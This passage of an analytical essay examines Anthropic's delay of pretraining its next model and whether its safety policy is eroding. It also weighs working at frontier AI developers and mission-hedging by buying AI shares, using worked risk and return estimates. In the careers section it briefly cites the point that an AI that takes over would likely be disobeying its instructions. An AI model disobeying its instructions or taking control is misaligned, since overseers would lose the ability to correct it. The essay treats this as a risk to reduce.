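In his November essay, Amodei announced steps that do affect research. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Unlike most of the year's other pauses, this one was not prompted by an incident.

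Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal.

The other new step is a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Unlike the Mythos delay, this wait covers internal research, but it slows that research very little. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one does, working with the old one for two more weeks delays progress by a little over two days.

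Six weeks is a larger loss, but still small relative to the company's speed. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if Anthropic made no progress for six of the next 52 weeks, it would make as much in the other 46 as it would have made in about 92 weeks at the earlier pace. The actual loss will be smaller because other work continues.

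Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company itself decides when its safety work is good enough. Amodei also does not say that anyone will check the 14 days. The blogger does find one piece of outside support in the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, filed on 26 October, where the company told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real.

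The prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. They still bought $81 billion of shares when the company listed on 19 November, the largest initial public offering on record. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, although MSCI was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. Investors evidently don't mind a delay of six weeks, but their reaction doesn't show how they would treat a delay of a year. Anthropic now also has many more shareholders to satisfy. As a public benefit corporation it must consider interests besides theirs, but its board decides how much weight to give those other interests.

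### Why distrust of rivals pays

Zarkesh published his letter four days before Amodei's essay. He argues that sincere people can reason their way into racing one step at a time. He doesn't accuse anyone at Anthropic of bad faith, and he thinks Amodei cares immensely about the world.

Altruists who believe that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good ought to want it ahead. Staying ahead then becomes close to a duty, and compromising on safety looks acceptable if the alternative is falling behind. Zarkesh says he was disturbed by how high the bar was for any decision that risked Anthropic falling behind. He cites the removal of the pause commitment. He also cites zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not store what business customers send to its models. Anthropic decided to stop offering it, then reversed that decision.

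If Anthropic has to lead because nobody else can be trusted to, then the better it thinks of OpenAI, the harder it becomes to defend its own acceleration of AI. It therefore has an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI, and so do its employees, who would otherwise have to consider that work they are proud of may have done harm. Zarkesh writes that he did not see how much this had affected his own reasoning until he left.

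Zarkesh fears that the result is less cooperation. In November OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models, a closely guarded measure of how well they predict text, and proposed that developers use it to pace themselves. He calls this "a true olive branch". He admits that perplexity is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and that OpenAI may expect to benefit from a limit based on it. But any mechanism will face reasonable objections, and he worries that Anthropic will be unable to tell its reasonable objections from those motivated by competition.

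In the letter, Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with valuable alignment research, important precedents on transparency and extensive work to raise awareness of the risks. He calls the outside evaluators, the delayed training run and the transfer of staff to safety meaningful sacrifices. He does not ask the company to close. He thinks it is in an extraordinary position to do good and no longer has to base its case on a low opinion of everyone else.

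Anthropic has a decent answer to part of this. An incentive to distrust rivals does not make the distrust mistaken, and OpenAI has given Anthropic some grounds for it, most recently by offering outside evaluators much less than Altman had pledged. Since September, Amodei has also been calling for the industry to agree on its pace and for the United States to coordinate with China, which a company that had given up on everyone else would not do. The best reply to Zarkesh would be for Amodei to say which agreement he would accept if it meant Anthropic losing its leading position, but he has not done so.

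The process can work without anyone reasoning badly, as the invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the careful company has already caused its six months of acceleration, which nobody can undo. If it drops out now, an ordinary developer builds the AI, and the risk is 20% plus 1.8 points, or 21.8%. If it stays but is now so much less careful that its own risk is 18%, the total is 21.3%. Staying is better, and remains better however many precautions the company gives up, as long as it is still slightly safer than its rivals.

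Both figures are worse than the 20% the world would have faced if the company had never existed. Each compromise was the right choice when it was made, but the overall course was still a mistake. The calculation leaves out any further acceleration the company causes by staying. It also leaves out the effect on governments and rivals if such a prominent developer stopped because it feared its own product. Either could make dropping out the better choice.

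### Building a lead and then spending it

Some supporters accept that a careful company has to race for now but expect it to stop racing at the end. The company would build a lead, reach nearly dangerous AI first, and use the months before others catch up to make that AI safe. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, an outsider's reconstruction of Anthropic's strategy, describes a similar plan. In it, the company stays at the frontier, develops roughly human-level AI that can help with alignment research, and at some point uses the political influence it has built up. thezvi doubts that there is such a definite plan, writing in *AI #196* that "The Plan is No Plan".

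The lead may be too short to reduce the risk much. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critical essay of 29 November 2026, argues that it may be under a month. Suppose that each month of work on a nearly dangerous model, with everything else stopped, lowers its risk by two percentage points. This is a generous assumption, almost seven times the monthly reduction used elsewhere in the example. A company whose only advantage was a one-month lead could then lower its risk from 20% to 18%, but it would need three months to reach 14%.

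If the lead is under a month, the November delay may already have used it up. That would count in Anthropic's favour, since it would mean the company was willing to fall behind, but it would also leave the company no lead to use for later delays.

A leading company also can't be sure how large its lead is, because rivals do not announce their unreleased models. If it thinks it is three months ahead but is only one month ahead, it will still be testing when a rival finishes. A thief who copies the model can erase the lead overnight, so Anthropic uses part of its delay to work on security. A leader may also be tempted to put off using its lead, which seems too short to be useful at first and, even once it is long, might grow with another month of research.

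AI that does AI research could change this. If the leader's models speed up its work before its rivals have anything similar, a lead of weeks might grow to many months, and the plan would look far more sensible. But the company would have to gain that lead through recursive self-improvement, the process it was hoping to slow down. It would also have to stop just as it was pulling away from everyone, which no frontier developer has yet had to do.

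### Telling a revision from erosion

Amodei defends the changes to Anthropic's safety policy as necessary flexibility, and his defence has some merit. It would also be a bad sign if a company never changed its safety policy. Anthropic wrote the first version of its policy when nobody knew how to measure most of the dangers it covered, and it was probably right to drop some of the rules.

It is useful to check whether the company set its conditions for stopping in advance. If it announces them before training the model, it cannot quietly move the threshold once the results are in. Outside verification matters because a pause that only the company can observe is hard to distinguish from an ordinary slowdown. Sacrifice matters because we can't learn what a company will do when it has something to lose from restraint that required it to give up nothing. The main episodes meet these tests unevenly.

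| Episode | Conditions fixed in advance | Outside verification | Cost borne |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to step aside, 2018 | A sample trigger, with OpenAI as the judge | None | None, as OpenAI has never acted on it |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Yes, in a written policy | Press reports only | About a week |
| Mythos, 2026 | No published threshold | Partners had the model | About four months of general sales |
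| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | No published threshold | The cancelled release was public | A flagship release, with a successor within two months |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, 2026 | Only that Anthropic must be satisfied | A statement in its prospectus | At least six weeks |

The costs have grown since 2025, which is encouraging, but the conditions have become vaguer, and the only clear written threshold in the table comes from the policy that Anthropic has since loosened. On these tests, Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment looks more like erosion than correction. The company announced the change openly, but the reason it gave was that rivals were moving fast, not that it had learned the danger was smaller. It also replaced a rule with goals that it grades itself on.

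OpenAI's latest promise is vaguer than its first. On the same day that Amodei's essay came out, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to commit to the same. As Tech Trenches points out, OpenAI set no threshold or timeline and named nobody to enforce the promise.

Anthropic could improve its record with little effort. It could say publicly before January which results would make it extend the delay, and let METR, which already has people inside the company, report whether Anthropic got those results.

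### The example with the careful developer's risk at 18%

If the careful developer's risk rises from 14% to 18% and the other base values stay the same, the company is still safer than its rivals, but it has lost two-thirds of its advantage. The cases in which it builds the AI first now contribute 0.25 × 18%, or 4.5 points, to the total risk. The cases in which a rival builds it first still contribute 15 points, and acceleration adds 1.8. The total risk is 21.3% with support, compared with 20% without it.

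| Careful developer's risk | Total risk with support | Acceleration at which support breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 19.8% | 6.7 months |
| 14% | 20.3% | 5 months |
| 16% | 20.8% | 3.3 months |
| 18% | 21.3% | 1.7 months |
| 20% | 21.8% | 0 months |

The 18% can also represent uncertainty about whether the company will keep its word. If its risk is 14% when it stays careful and the same 20% as everyone else's when it doesn't, an average of 18% implies a one-in-three chance that it stays careful. With six months of acceleration, support would raise the risk even if the company were certain to stay careful. With two months, support lowers the risk only if the chance that the company stays careful is above 40%.

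A company that becomes less careful can still make up for it by influencing its rivals, but that influence has to be stronger. At 14%, the company only had to lower its rivals' risk by 0.4 points. At 18%, it would have to lower their risk by more than 1.7 points, and to persuade them to adopt precautions that it was giving up.

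## Whether to work for a frontier developer

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the industry, after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints his statement, which says that "neither company is acting responsibly". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger nevertheless chose to stay at Anthropic, which he said was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

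Someone who expects advanced AI within a few years could agree with both men about the danger and still not know whether to accept a job offer from a frontier developer.

Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and that he found its efforts sincere. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he expected the pressure to race to make people cut corners. His main objection, which Anthropic could not have met by being more careful, was that private companies should not be taking this gamble at all, and that none of them could do it responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

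### The case for always declining

Some critics advise all engineers who consult them against working for a frontier developer. They argue that these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, that none of them is on track to make such AI safe, and that most of their safety work enables or excuses further scaling. They also answer each of the usual reasons for joining.

The first reason to work for a developer is to do research with the best models, a great deal of computing power and many of the best colleagues. Critics grant that this has produced landmark work, but say that developers put far more effort into capabilities and will use any safety result that also makes a model more useful. A researcher may also sign an agreement that stops her from taking what she learns elsewhere. Critics add that one more researcher would not improve the odds much. This is true,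 but it also applies to most jobs outside the developers.

Defenders reply that if alignment research at a developer can succeed at all, its benefits will far outweigh the harm of one researcher slightly speeding up the race. They think the critics are really claiming that developers will fail at alignment where nonprofits could succeed, and that they should argue for this openly. Some critics do argue this. They say that developers' leaders only pretend to care about safety and would sideline anyone whose worries got in the way of business. Defenders point out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a public statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

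Whether to work for a frontier developer depends largely on what kind of technical work alignment requires. If that work resembles ordinary machine learning on large models, as RLHF did, the developers are the natural place to do it. If it requires new theory, a researcher can do it almost anywhere. An applicant can probably judge which is true of her own research better than she can judge what Altman privately believes.

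The next reason for joining is to influence the company from inside. The critics note that many safety-minded people at OpenAI tried to steer the company and ended up leaving. They are also sceptical of joining in order to blow the whistle later, because senior staff see the important information first, a person can usually blow the whistle only once, and no single piece of evidence may ever be clear enough to convince outsiders.

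Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, is more hopeful. He calls the record of staff objecting loudly, and sometimes quitting in public, "pretty remarkable" for the modest effort involved, and attributes it partly to companies' fear that their employees will come to see them as the bad guys. Coxon's case partly supports him. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, yet his post had over 115 million views within about a day. But he gave a general warning and revealed no secret, so his case is little evidence of whether a junior employee would learn of a hidden danger in time.

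People also say that someone less careful would otherwise take the job. The critics object that this assumes there is nothing better to do outside the companies, when the public largely supports regulation and a crisis can change the law quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) also questions this argument. It argues that an offer is evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the next person in line, and that high salaries suggest the companies are short of talent. If so, a capability engineer does more harm than the argument implies, and a safety researcher does more good.

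The last consideration is career value. The critics say that anyone good enough to get a research job at a frontier developer can already do good research elsewhere, and will get little mentoring at the developer. 80,000 Hours, however, ranks these companies among the best places to gain experience and contacts. It does warn that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of a former employee who still owns shares. Experience is worth less to someone who expects advanced AI within a few years, since she would have less time to use it.

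### Does safety work mainly make a company look safe?

Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that even safety researchers do harm there. Their presence makes a company look serious, which helps it recruit idealistic capability researchers, lobby politicians and sell to customers. Their methods for inspecting and controlling models also help engineers build products. Under competitive pressure, managers can order them to do work they did not join to do.

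One commenter answered that if a good safety researcher refuses the job, a worse one will take it, and the company will look nearly as safe as before. He thought careful people should take even capability jobs, partly because colleagues find it easier to dismiss a worried safety specialist than a worried engineer. This is a fair reply to Ellen about one person's choice, but Ellen was also thinking about many people choosing together. Ellen argued that if organisations such as 80,000 Hours stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would learn that it might have to restrict the companies. Losing one researcher does a company little harm, but it would notice if the people it most wanted to impress stopped applying.

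Ellen had also complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board described roles in product engineering and IT support as "handpicked" to tackle the world's most pressing problems. 80,000 Hours removed one listing, kept most of the others, and replied that working at these companies, even outside safety, can be the best career step for some readers. Anthropic's Karnofsky co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder.

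### Joining without trusting the plan

Joe Carlsmith makes the most candid case for joining. He left the funder Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design the document that sets out Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he writes that advanced AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic could play an important part in this. He also writes that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk", which is very close to Coxon's objection.

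He joined because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. He believes that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He doesn't think this settles whether to work there, because someone can do good work inside an institution that does harm overall. He agrees that restraining AI development is extremely important but doesn't want everyone to bet on it, since a pause mainly provides time for safety research that somebody still has to do.

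Carlsmith raises a good objection to his own job, which is that an AI that takes over will probably be disobeying its instructions, so writing better ones may not help much. He gives this some weight but still thinks the work is worth trying. He also concedes that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent, which makes it harder for the field to criticise the company, and says he is "biting the bullet" on adding to the problem.

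Coxon and Carlsmith differ more in their assigned work than in their beliefs. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so if he had stayed he would have been doing the work he wanted the industry to slow down.

### What each job adds

Capability research does the most to speed up the race to build advanced AI. 80,000 Hours thinks that scaling up pretraining speeds it up more than fine-tuning existing models or building products on them, although good products attract investment. Infrastructure work belongs with capability research, because computing clusters determine how large the next training run can be.

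Safety research has mixed effects. It can speed up product development, as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did, and a developer can train its models to score well on a test meant to detect danger. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much alignment research lowers risk on balance.

Security work is easier to defend. Thieves could strip a stolen model of its safeguards, and 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models is useful however responsible the company is. The value of policy work depends far more on the employer. Anthropic's lobbyists, for instance, had to defend its draft federal bill. Vendrov (2026) recalls in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* that when he worked there, the policy team aimed to be the American government's most trusted adviser on AI. Someone in that role could do a great deal of good or harm, but would not choose the company's position herself.

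80,000 Hours advises people against taking any other role, from sales to human resources, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to want the company to succeed.

### Three job offers compared

In the base example, a month of acceleration adds 0.3 percentage points of risk, so a day adds 0.01. Suppose the careful developer employs 2,000 people on capabilities, who together produce its 25% chance of building the AI first and its six months of acceleration. It also employs 200 safety researchers, who together account for the whole six-point gap between its risk and its rivals'. Suppose also that each new employee is 10% better than the next-best candidate.

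An average capability engineer accounts for about 130 minutes of the six months. Only a tenth of that comes from hiring her instead of the next candidate, so she brings dangerous AI forward by 13 minutes. She also makes the careful developer slightly more likely to win, which lowers the risk by as much as an 11-minute delay would.

An average safety researcher lowers the developer's own risk by 0.03 points, and a tenth of that is 0.003 points. This helps only in the quarter of cases where the developer wins, so total risk falls by 0.00075 points, the same reduction as a delay of 1 hour and 48 minutes. If her work also speeds up products, at half the engineer's rate, that offsets about 6 minutes of this benefit.

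She might instead join an outside evaluator whose 50 staff together lower every developer's risk by half a percentage point. Such organisations have fewer applicants, so suppose she is 50% better than the next-best applicant.

| | Capability engineer | Safety researcher | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| People doing the work | 2,000 | 200 | 50 |
| Advantage over the next candidate | 10% | 10% | 50% |
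| Benefit, as minutes of delay | 11 | 108 | 720 |
| Cost, in minutes of acceleration | 13 | 6 | 0 |

All of these inputs are guesses, and so is the assumption that each employee is average. The result for the capability engineer follows from the result for her employer, because the estimate gives her work the same ratio of harm to benefit as the company's. If she thinks the company makes the world safer, then by this estimate her work does too, by a tiny amount.

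The safety researcher's result depends mostly on how much safety research achieves. Her job does more good than harm if all 200 researchers together lower the developer's risk by at least about 0.4 points. The critics who advise always declining such jobs would say the true reduction is near zero, while Hubinger and Carlsmith presumably think it is higher.

The advantage over the next candidate matters most when comparing the two safety jobs. If the advantage were 10% at the evaluator too, that job would be worth 144 minutes, not much more than the one at the developer. The calculation also leaves out what the unsuccessful candidates do next. Those turned down for a capability job will often take one at a rival, while those turned down for a safety job may go to a nonprofit.

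### When only a few years are left

If dangerous AI is two years away, a new institute may still be hiring when it arrives, and a new law may not yet be in force. The developers are already training the models that matter, so work inside these companies may be the only work that has an effect in time. But each month of capabilities work also does more harm when few months are left. Short timelines therefore make the choice of job more important, strengthening the case for safety research on the newest models and weakening the case for taking a capabilities job now to do something useful later.

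They also favour people who already work at a frontier developer. A newcomer needs months to learn the job and longer to gain access to the most sensitive information, so a senior researcher may have good reason to stay even if she would be wrong to take the same job today. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells current employees that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It cites OpenAI staff whose concerns about the company's political activities led to clarifications and commitments.

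Outside organisations are short of people. METR has six people working inside Anthropic, which employs thousands, and government institutes can't match the companies' pay. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR at the end of August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. His move also shows that experience at a frontier company can be useful to outside organisations. But every safety researcher following him would be a mistake, because evaluators learn much of what they know from talking to well-informed company staff.

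### How good intentions wear away

Shares give employees a reason to stay and to want the company to grow. At Anthropic they begin to vest after six months, according to Axios. Coxon left two months before his would have, though he kept his OpenAI shares. He said he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

Commenters on Carlsmith's essay asked why someone whose work might lead him to call for a halt would accept shares. Another Anthropic employee replied that he hardly ever thought about his equity when he argued for something commercially costly. Another commenter pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Carlsmith agreed that he had a conflict of interest. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly to donate and partly for his own security and his family, and to give them up later if that seemed right.

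Giving the money away does not remove the conflict, since a donor also wants the shares to be worth more. The employee said that Anthropic matches donations from relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their equity, which gives those donors even more reason to want the price to rise.

Standards can slip even when money is not involved. Coxon described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh noticed only after he left how much distrust of rivals had shaped his reasoning. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" (Tech Brew, 2026). All three left, so they are more likely than colleagues who stayed to have found the pressure serious.

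Employees may limit what they say because of a contract or just because they don't want to upset colleagues. Until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or mention that they had signed. Carlsmith expected social pressure at Anthropic even with a generous agreement.

An employee can look for signs of all this. She may keep postponing her departure until just after the next vesting date, or dismiss a result that she once thought should stop a training run. Her job may have moved towards capabilities work without her agreeing to it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies steering applicants for safety roles towards other jobs before hiring them.

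### What to write down before joining

It is easiest to say what would make one leave before there is a salary to lose. "If the company becomes irresponsible" is too vague to be useful. The following conditions would be easier to check:

- The company moves her to work that mainly makes models more capable.
- It releases a model, or uses it for its own research, after its safety staff have concluded that the precautions are inadequate.
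- It drops a safety commitment without evidence that the danger has shrunk.
- It stops her from speaking publicly about the risks of AI.

The last is close to a condition Carlsmith set for himself. He wrote that if he could not do roughly the public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

Some conditions will still need judgement. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone. Asked a similar question, Karnofsky said he would no longer want to take part if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade anyone else to act. An employee should therefore also write down what she would do in unclear cases, even if she would only stop working on the model and ask for an outside review.

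An employee who has listed the conditions under which she would quit should give a copy to someone else, preferably a friend who understands the risks and owns no shares in the company. She can't show the friend confidential documents, but she can say whether a condition has been met, if her contract allows it. She will also need enough savings to quit without another job lined up.

A candidate should settle what she may say in public before she signs. Carlsmith's agreement with Anthropic requires him to get approval to write about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely about AI as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. She should also ask whether she could criticise the company after leaving, and whether she would lose any shares if she did.

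At Anthropic, the fifth month would be a good time for the first review, because by then she will know what the job is like and will not yet own any shares.

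## Whether to put money into AI companies

An engineer who turns down a job at a frontier developer may still own a small part of the industry through her pension fund. If she thinks AI is dangerous, she could sell those shares, ignore them or buy more. There is a serious case for buying more, even though it sounds perverse.

### Funding that grows with the problem

The idea of mission hedging comes from *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017). One of its examples is a foundation that fights lung cancer. If smoking rises, tobacco shares do well and the foundation has more people to help, so holding more of those shares than an ordinary investor would gives it extra money when the need is greatest. If smoking falls, the foundation loses money but has less to do.

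Roth Tran splits the effect of moving money between two assets into three parts: the difference in expected return, the difference in exposure to the whole market, and how closely each company's own ups and downs match the times when the foundation's money does the most good. Ordinary investors try to diversify away company-specific ups and downs, but a mission hedger wants those that match these times.

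The strategy works only if money does more good as the problem grows. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit helps more people when more people smoke. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that hers was "a specific strategy for specific foundations" and not an argument against divestment in general.

Writers in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, soon applied the idea to AI. If AI advances quickly, AI shares will probably rise sharply, and money for safety research may be worth more because there will be less time for the research.

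### When the hedge pays

A model with two possible futures shows what has to be true. Suppose AI comes soon with probability p and late with probability 1 − p, and that a dollar does k times as much good if it comes soon. The donor has logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of her fund adds the same amount of good. She wants to maximise

p × k × ln(F) + (1 − p) × ln(S)

where F is the size of her fund if AI comes soon and S is its size if AI comes late.

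An ordinary portfolio multiplies her money by M in both futures. AI shares multiply it by A if AI comes soon and by B if it comes late, with A above M and B below it. Each dollar she moves into AI shares adds A − M to F and takes M − B from S. If she owns no AI shares yet, F and S are equal, so the size of the fund cancels out and the first dollar helps if

p × k × (A − M) > (1 − p) × (M − B)

Suppose the ordinary portfolio turns $100 into $150. There is a one-in-four chance that AI comes soon, in which case AI shares turn $100 into $300. Otherwise they leave it at $100. Both investments return $150 on average. The left side is then 0.375 × k and the right side is 0.375, so the first dollar put into AI shares helps whenever k is above 1. If AI shares left her with only $90 when AI came late, k would have to be above 1.2.

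When the average returns are equal, the donor does best to have k times as much money in the early future as in the late one. At k = 2 she should put 60% of her fund into AI shares, which leaves her with $240 in the early future or $120 in the late one. At k = 3 she should put all of it into AI shares. That is an alarming amount to hold in one industry, and it follows from assuming that AI shares rise and fall only with the arrival of AI.

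### Two points a year, or minus one

One early calculation for AI assumed that AI shares would return 20% a year for ten years if AI came soon, and that money would then be ten times as useful. It also assumed that the shares' average return would be slightly lower than the whole market's, so that the hedge would not depend on beating the market. On these assumptions, the hedge was worth about as much as two extra percentage points of return a year.

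A critic replied that this ignored volatility, which is how much returns swing from year to year. Large swings reduce compound growth, since a fund that loses half its value has to double to recover. The compound return is roughly the average yearly return minus half the square of the volatility. If the market has a volatility of 15% and a compound return of 5%, its average yearly return is about 6.1%. AI shares with the same average return but a volatility of 30% would compound at only 1.6%. The critic used 1.3% instead in the final calculation and found that the hedge now cost 1.1 points a year.

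Assuming a 2% chance that AI comes soon roughly reproduces both results. With logarithmic utility, one can average the growth rates in the two futures, weighting each by its probability times the usefulness of money in it. If money is ten times as useful when AI comes soon, that future gets a weight of 0.2 (0.02 × 10), and the future where AI comes late gets 0.98.

| Overall return on AI shares | Usefulness of money if AI comes soon | Value of the hedge, in points a year |
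|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 10 times | +1.9 |
| 1.3% | 10 times | −1.1 |
| 1.3% | 100 times | +8.4 |

The critic agreed that the hedge looks good again if the money is a hundred times as useful, and put its value at 24 points. That can't be a real annual return, since the shares never earn more than 20% in the example. The critic seems to have counted the money's greater usefulness as if it were interest.

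The loss of 1.1 points also comes from putting the whole fund into AI shares. The damage from volatility grows with the square of the holding, so a small holding does little harm. When the critic used a computer to find the best mix, the result was 8.2% in AI shares, though the critic called the inputs fairly arbitrary.

### Why Dickens preferred to borrow

Dickens (2022) gave the most thorough analysis, in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, and reached a mostly negative answer. The analysis covered how the value of money depends on AI progress, how unpredictable that progress is, and how closely any investment follows it.

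For the first question, he imagined researchers drawing ideas from an urn. Funding one more draw matters more if AI is close, because if AI is far off, somebody else will probably draw the crucial idea later. He therefore assumed that the value of money rises in proportion to AI progress, but admitted that he had little justification for that exact form. The relationship could even run the other way, because extra money is worth less if AI comes so fast that no amount of research would be enough.

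Dickens's estimates of how much AI progress varies from year to year ran from 4% to 20%, depending on whether he used industry revenues, test scores or forecasts. He had more trouble finding a good hedge. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with scores on AI tests, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two move together exactly. The correlation for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was 0.15. He concluded that a simple portfolio would reach 0.3 at best and that even a clever one would probably not exceed 0.5.

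He then compared the hedge with a global mix of shares and bonds, bought partly with borrowed money.

| Yearly variation in AI progress | Correlation the hedge needs in order to win |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation is enough |

The diversified portfolio is hard to beat because it is steadier, so an investor can borrow to buy more of it until it is as risky as the AI shares. Dickens expected it to return 12% a year at a volatility of 30%, while on his inputs AI shares at the same volatility would return about 8%. AI shares would have to beat their own expected return by four percentage points to match it, so the diversified portfolio could easily earn more even if AI advances fast. The hedge did worse than a more specialised portfolio, which he expected to earn 19%, even on optimistic assumptions.

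A business has a much better reason to hedge than a safety donor does. If a baker has a 10% profit margin and wheat is her only cost, a 5% rise in the price of wheat wipes out almost half her profit, and she can buy contracts that track that price. A small speedup in AI does not raise the value of a safety donor's money nearly as much, and no stock tracks AI progress as closely as those contracts track wheat prices.

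Borrowing exposes investors to large losses. By Dickens's own figures, a well-diversified portfolio at that level of risk would have lost about 70% in the 2008 recession and 85% in the Great Depression. Few charities could keep paying their staff through such losses. He thinks investors who can't borrow should probably hedge, and that group must include many ordinary donors.

Dickens's data are also old. In 2022 the leading AI research happened inside companies such as Google, whose share price depended mostly on other things. Investors can now buy shares in Anthropic itself, which are probably a closer hedge, but Anthropic listed in November 2026, so its price history is too short to show how close. However, Dickens also assumed that almost no safety donors were hedging yet. Donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares are already hedging, whatever their reasons for holding them, so one more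 dollar of hedging adds less.

### A hedge or a bet

People who buy AI shares because they fear AI often have a second reason to buy them. They think other investors underestimate how fast AI will improve, so they expect the shares to beat the market. This is an ordinary bet, and it can be right even if the hedge is wrong, and vice versa. A donor can tell whether she is hedging or betting by asking whether she would still buy the shares if she thought they were fairly priced.

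A successful bet on AI shares can easily outweigh the case against hedging. With fairly unfavourable inputs, Dickens found that AI shares had to beat the market by only one percentage point a year to look better than the global portfolio, but by ten to look better than his specialised portfolio. Even a donor who forecasts AI correctly might not win the bet, because the profits might go to a company the donor does not own, or to its customers, or the share price might already reflect them. In the comments on his essay, Dickens noted that fast-growing companies as a group have done worse than the market, although the few best performers usually come from that group.

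### Insurance for one's own income

An investor who fears for her wages has the simpler aim of offsetting their loss. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models a household that could lose out in a sudden leap in AI. In the main example, the leap raises total output by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by 25%. AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' rise by a fifth. AI shares therefore pay most when the household is poorer and each dollar is worth about three times as much to it.

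Investors will pay extra for that protection. If the leap has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares in the model cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. If the leap would also have a 20% chance of killing everyone, those figures fall to 20.5 and 12, because shares are worth nothing to households that don't survive.

Chen had AI agents write the whole paper except the preface and most of an appendix. He warns in the preface that one result is wrong as written: the claim that households may block beneficial AI because they can't insure themselves against losing out. The paper's prices don't rely on that claim, but they are based on invented values, so they can't show how much of the real price of AI shares reflects their value as insurance.

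If the premium exists, safety donors would be buying AI shares at a price that other people had already bid up to protect their own incomes. The shares would then earn less on average than the rest of the market, and k would have to be higher to make up for it.

The protection is also small for people with little to invest. Suppose a translator earns $60,000 a year and has saved $50,000. If she puts all of it into AI shares and they triple, she gains $100,000, which is less than two years' pay.

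### Does buying shares speed up AI?

A company receives money when it sells new shares, but not when one investor buys existing shares from another. Lyft, the taxi app, raised $2.34 billion by selling 32.5 million shares in 2019, according to Dollars & Sense's *Leveraging Financial Markets for Social Justice*. When those buyers later sold their shares on the stock exchange, Lyft got nothing. Likewise, an investor who bought newly issued shares in Anthropic's offering helped pay for its next models, while one who bought from another shareholder a week later did not.

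*Socially Responsible Divestment* (2024) points out that trading in existing shares can still affect a company indirectly. More buyers raise the share price, so the company can raise the same amount of money by selling fewer shares, and the shares it pays its staff are worth more. For most investors this effect is tiny. Roth Tran reviews evidence that joining the S&P 500, which forces many funds to buy, raises a company's share price by up to 3%. In one model, environmentally minded investors would need to control about a fifth of all investment in a polluting company before their refusal to hold it would make the company clean up. Even the boycott of companies doing business in South Africa under apartheid had no clear effect on share prices.

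Most of this evidence comes from established companies that fund their growth from their own revenue. Companies that depend on selling shares to finance their growth respond more to their share price, and several AI developers fit that description. So trading existing shares probably has a larger effect on AI companies than on tobacco companies, though any one investor's effect is still small.

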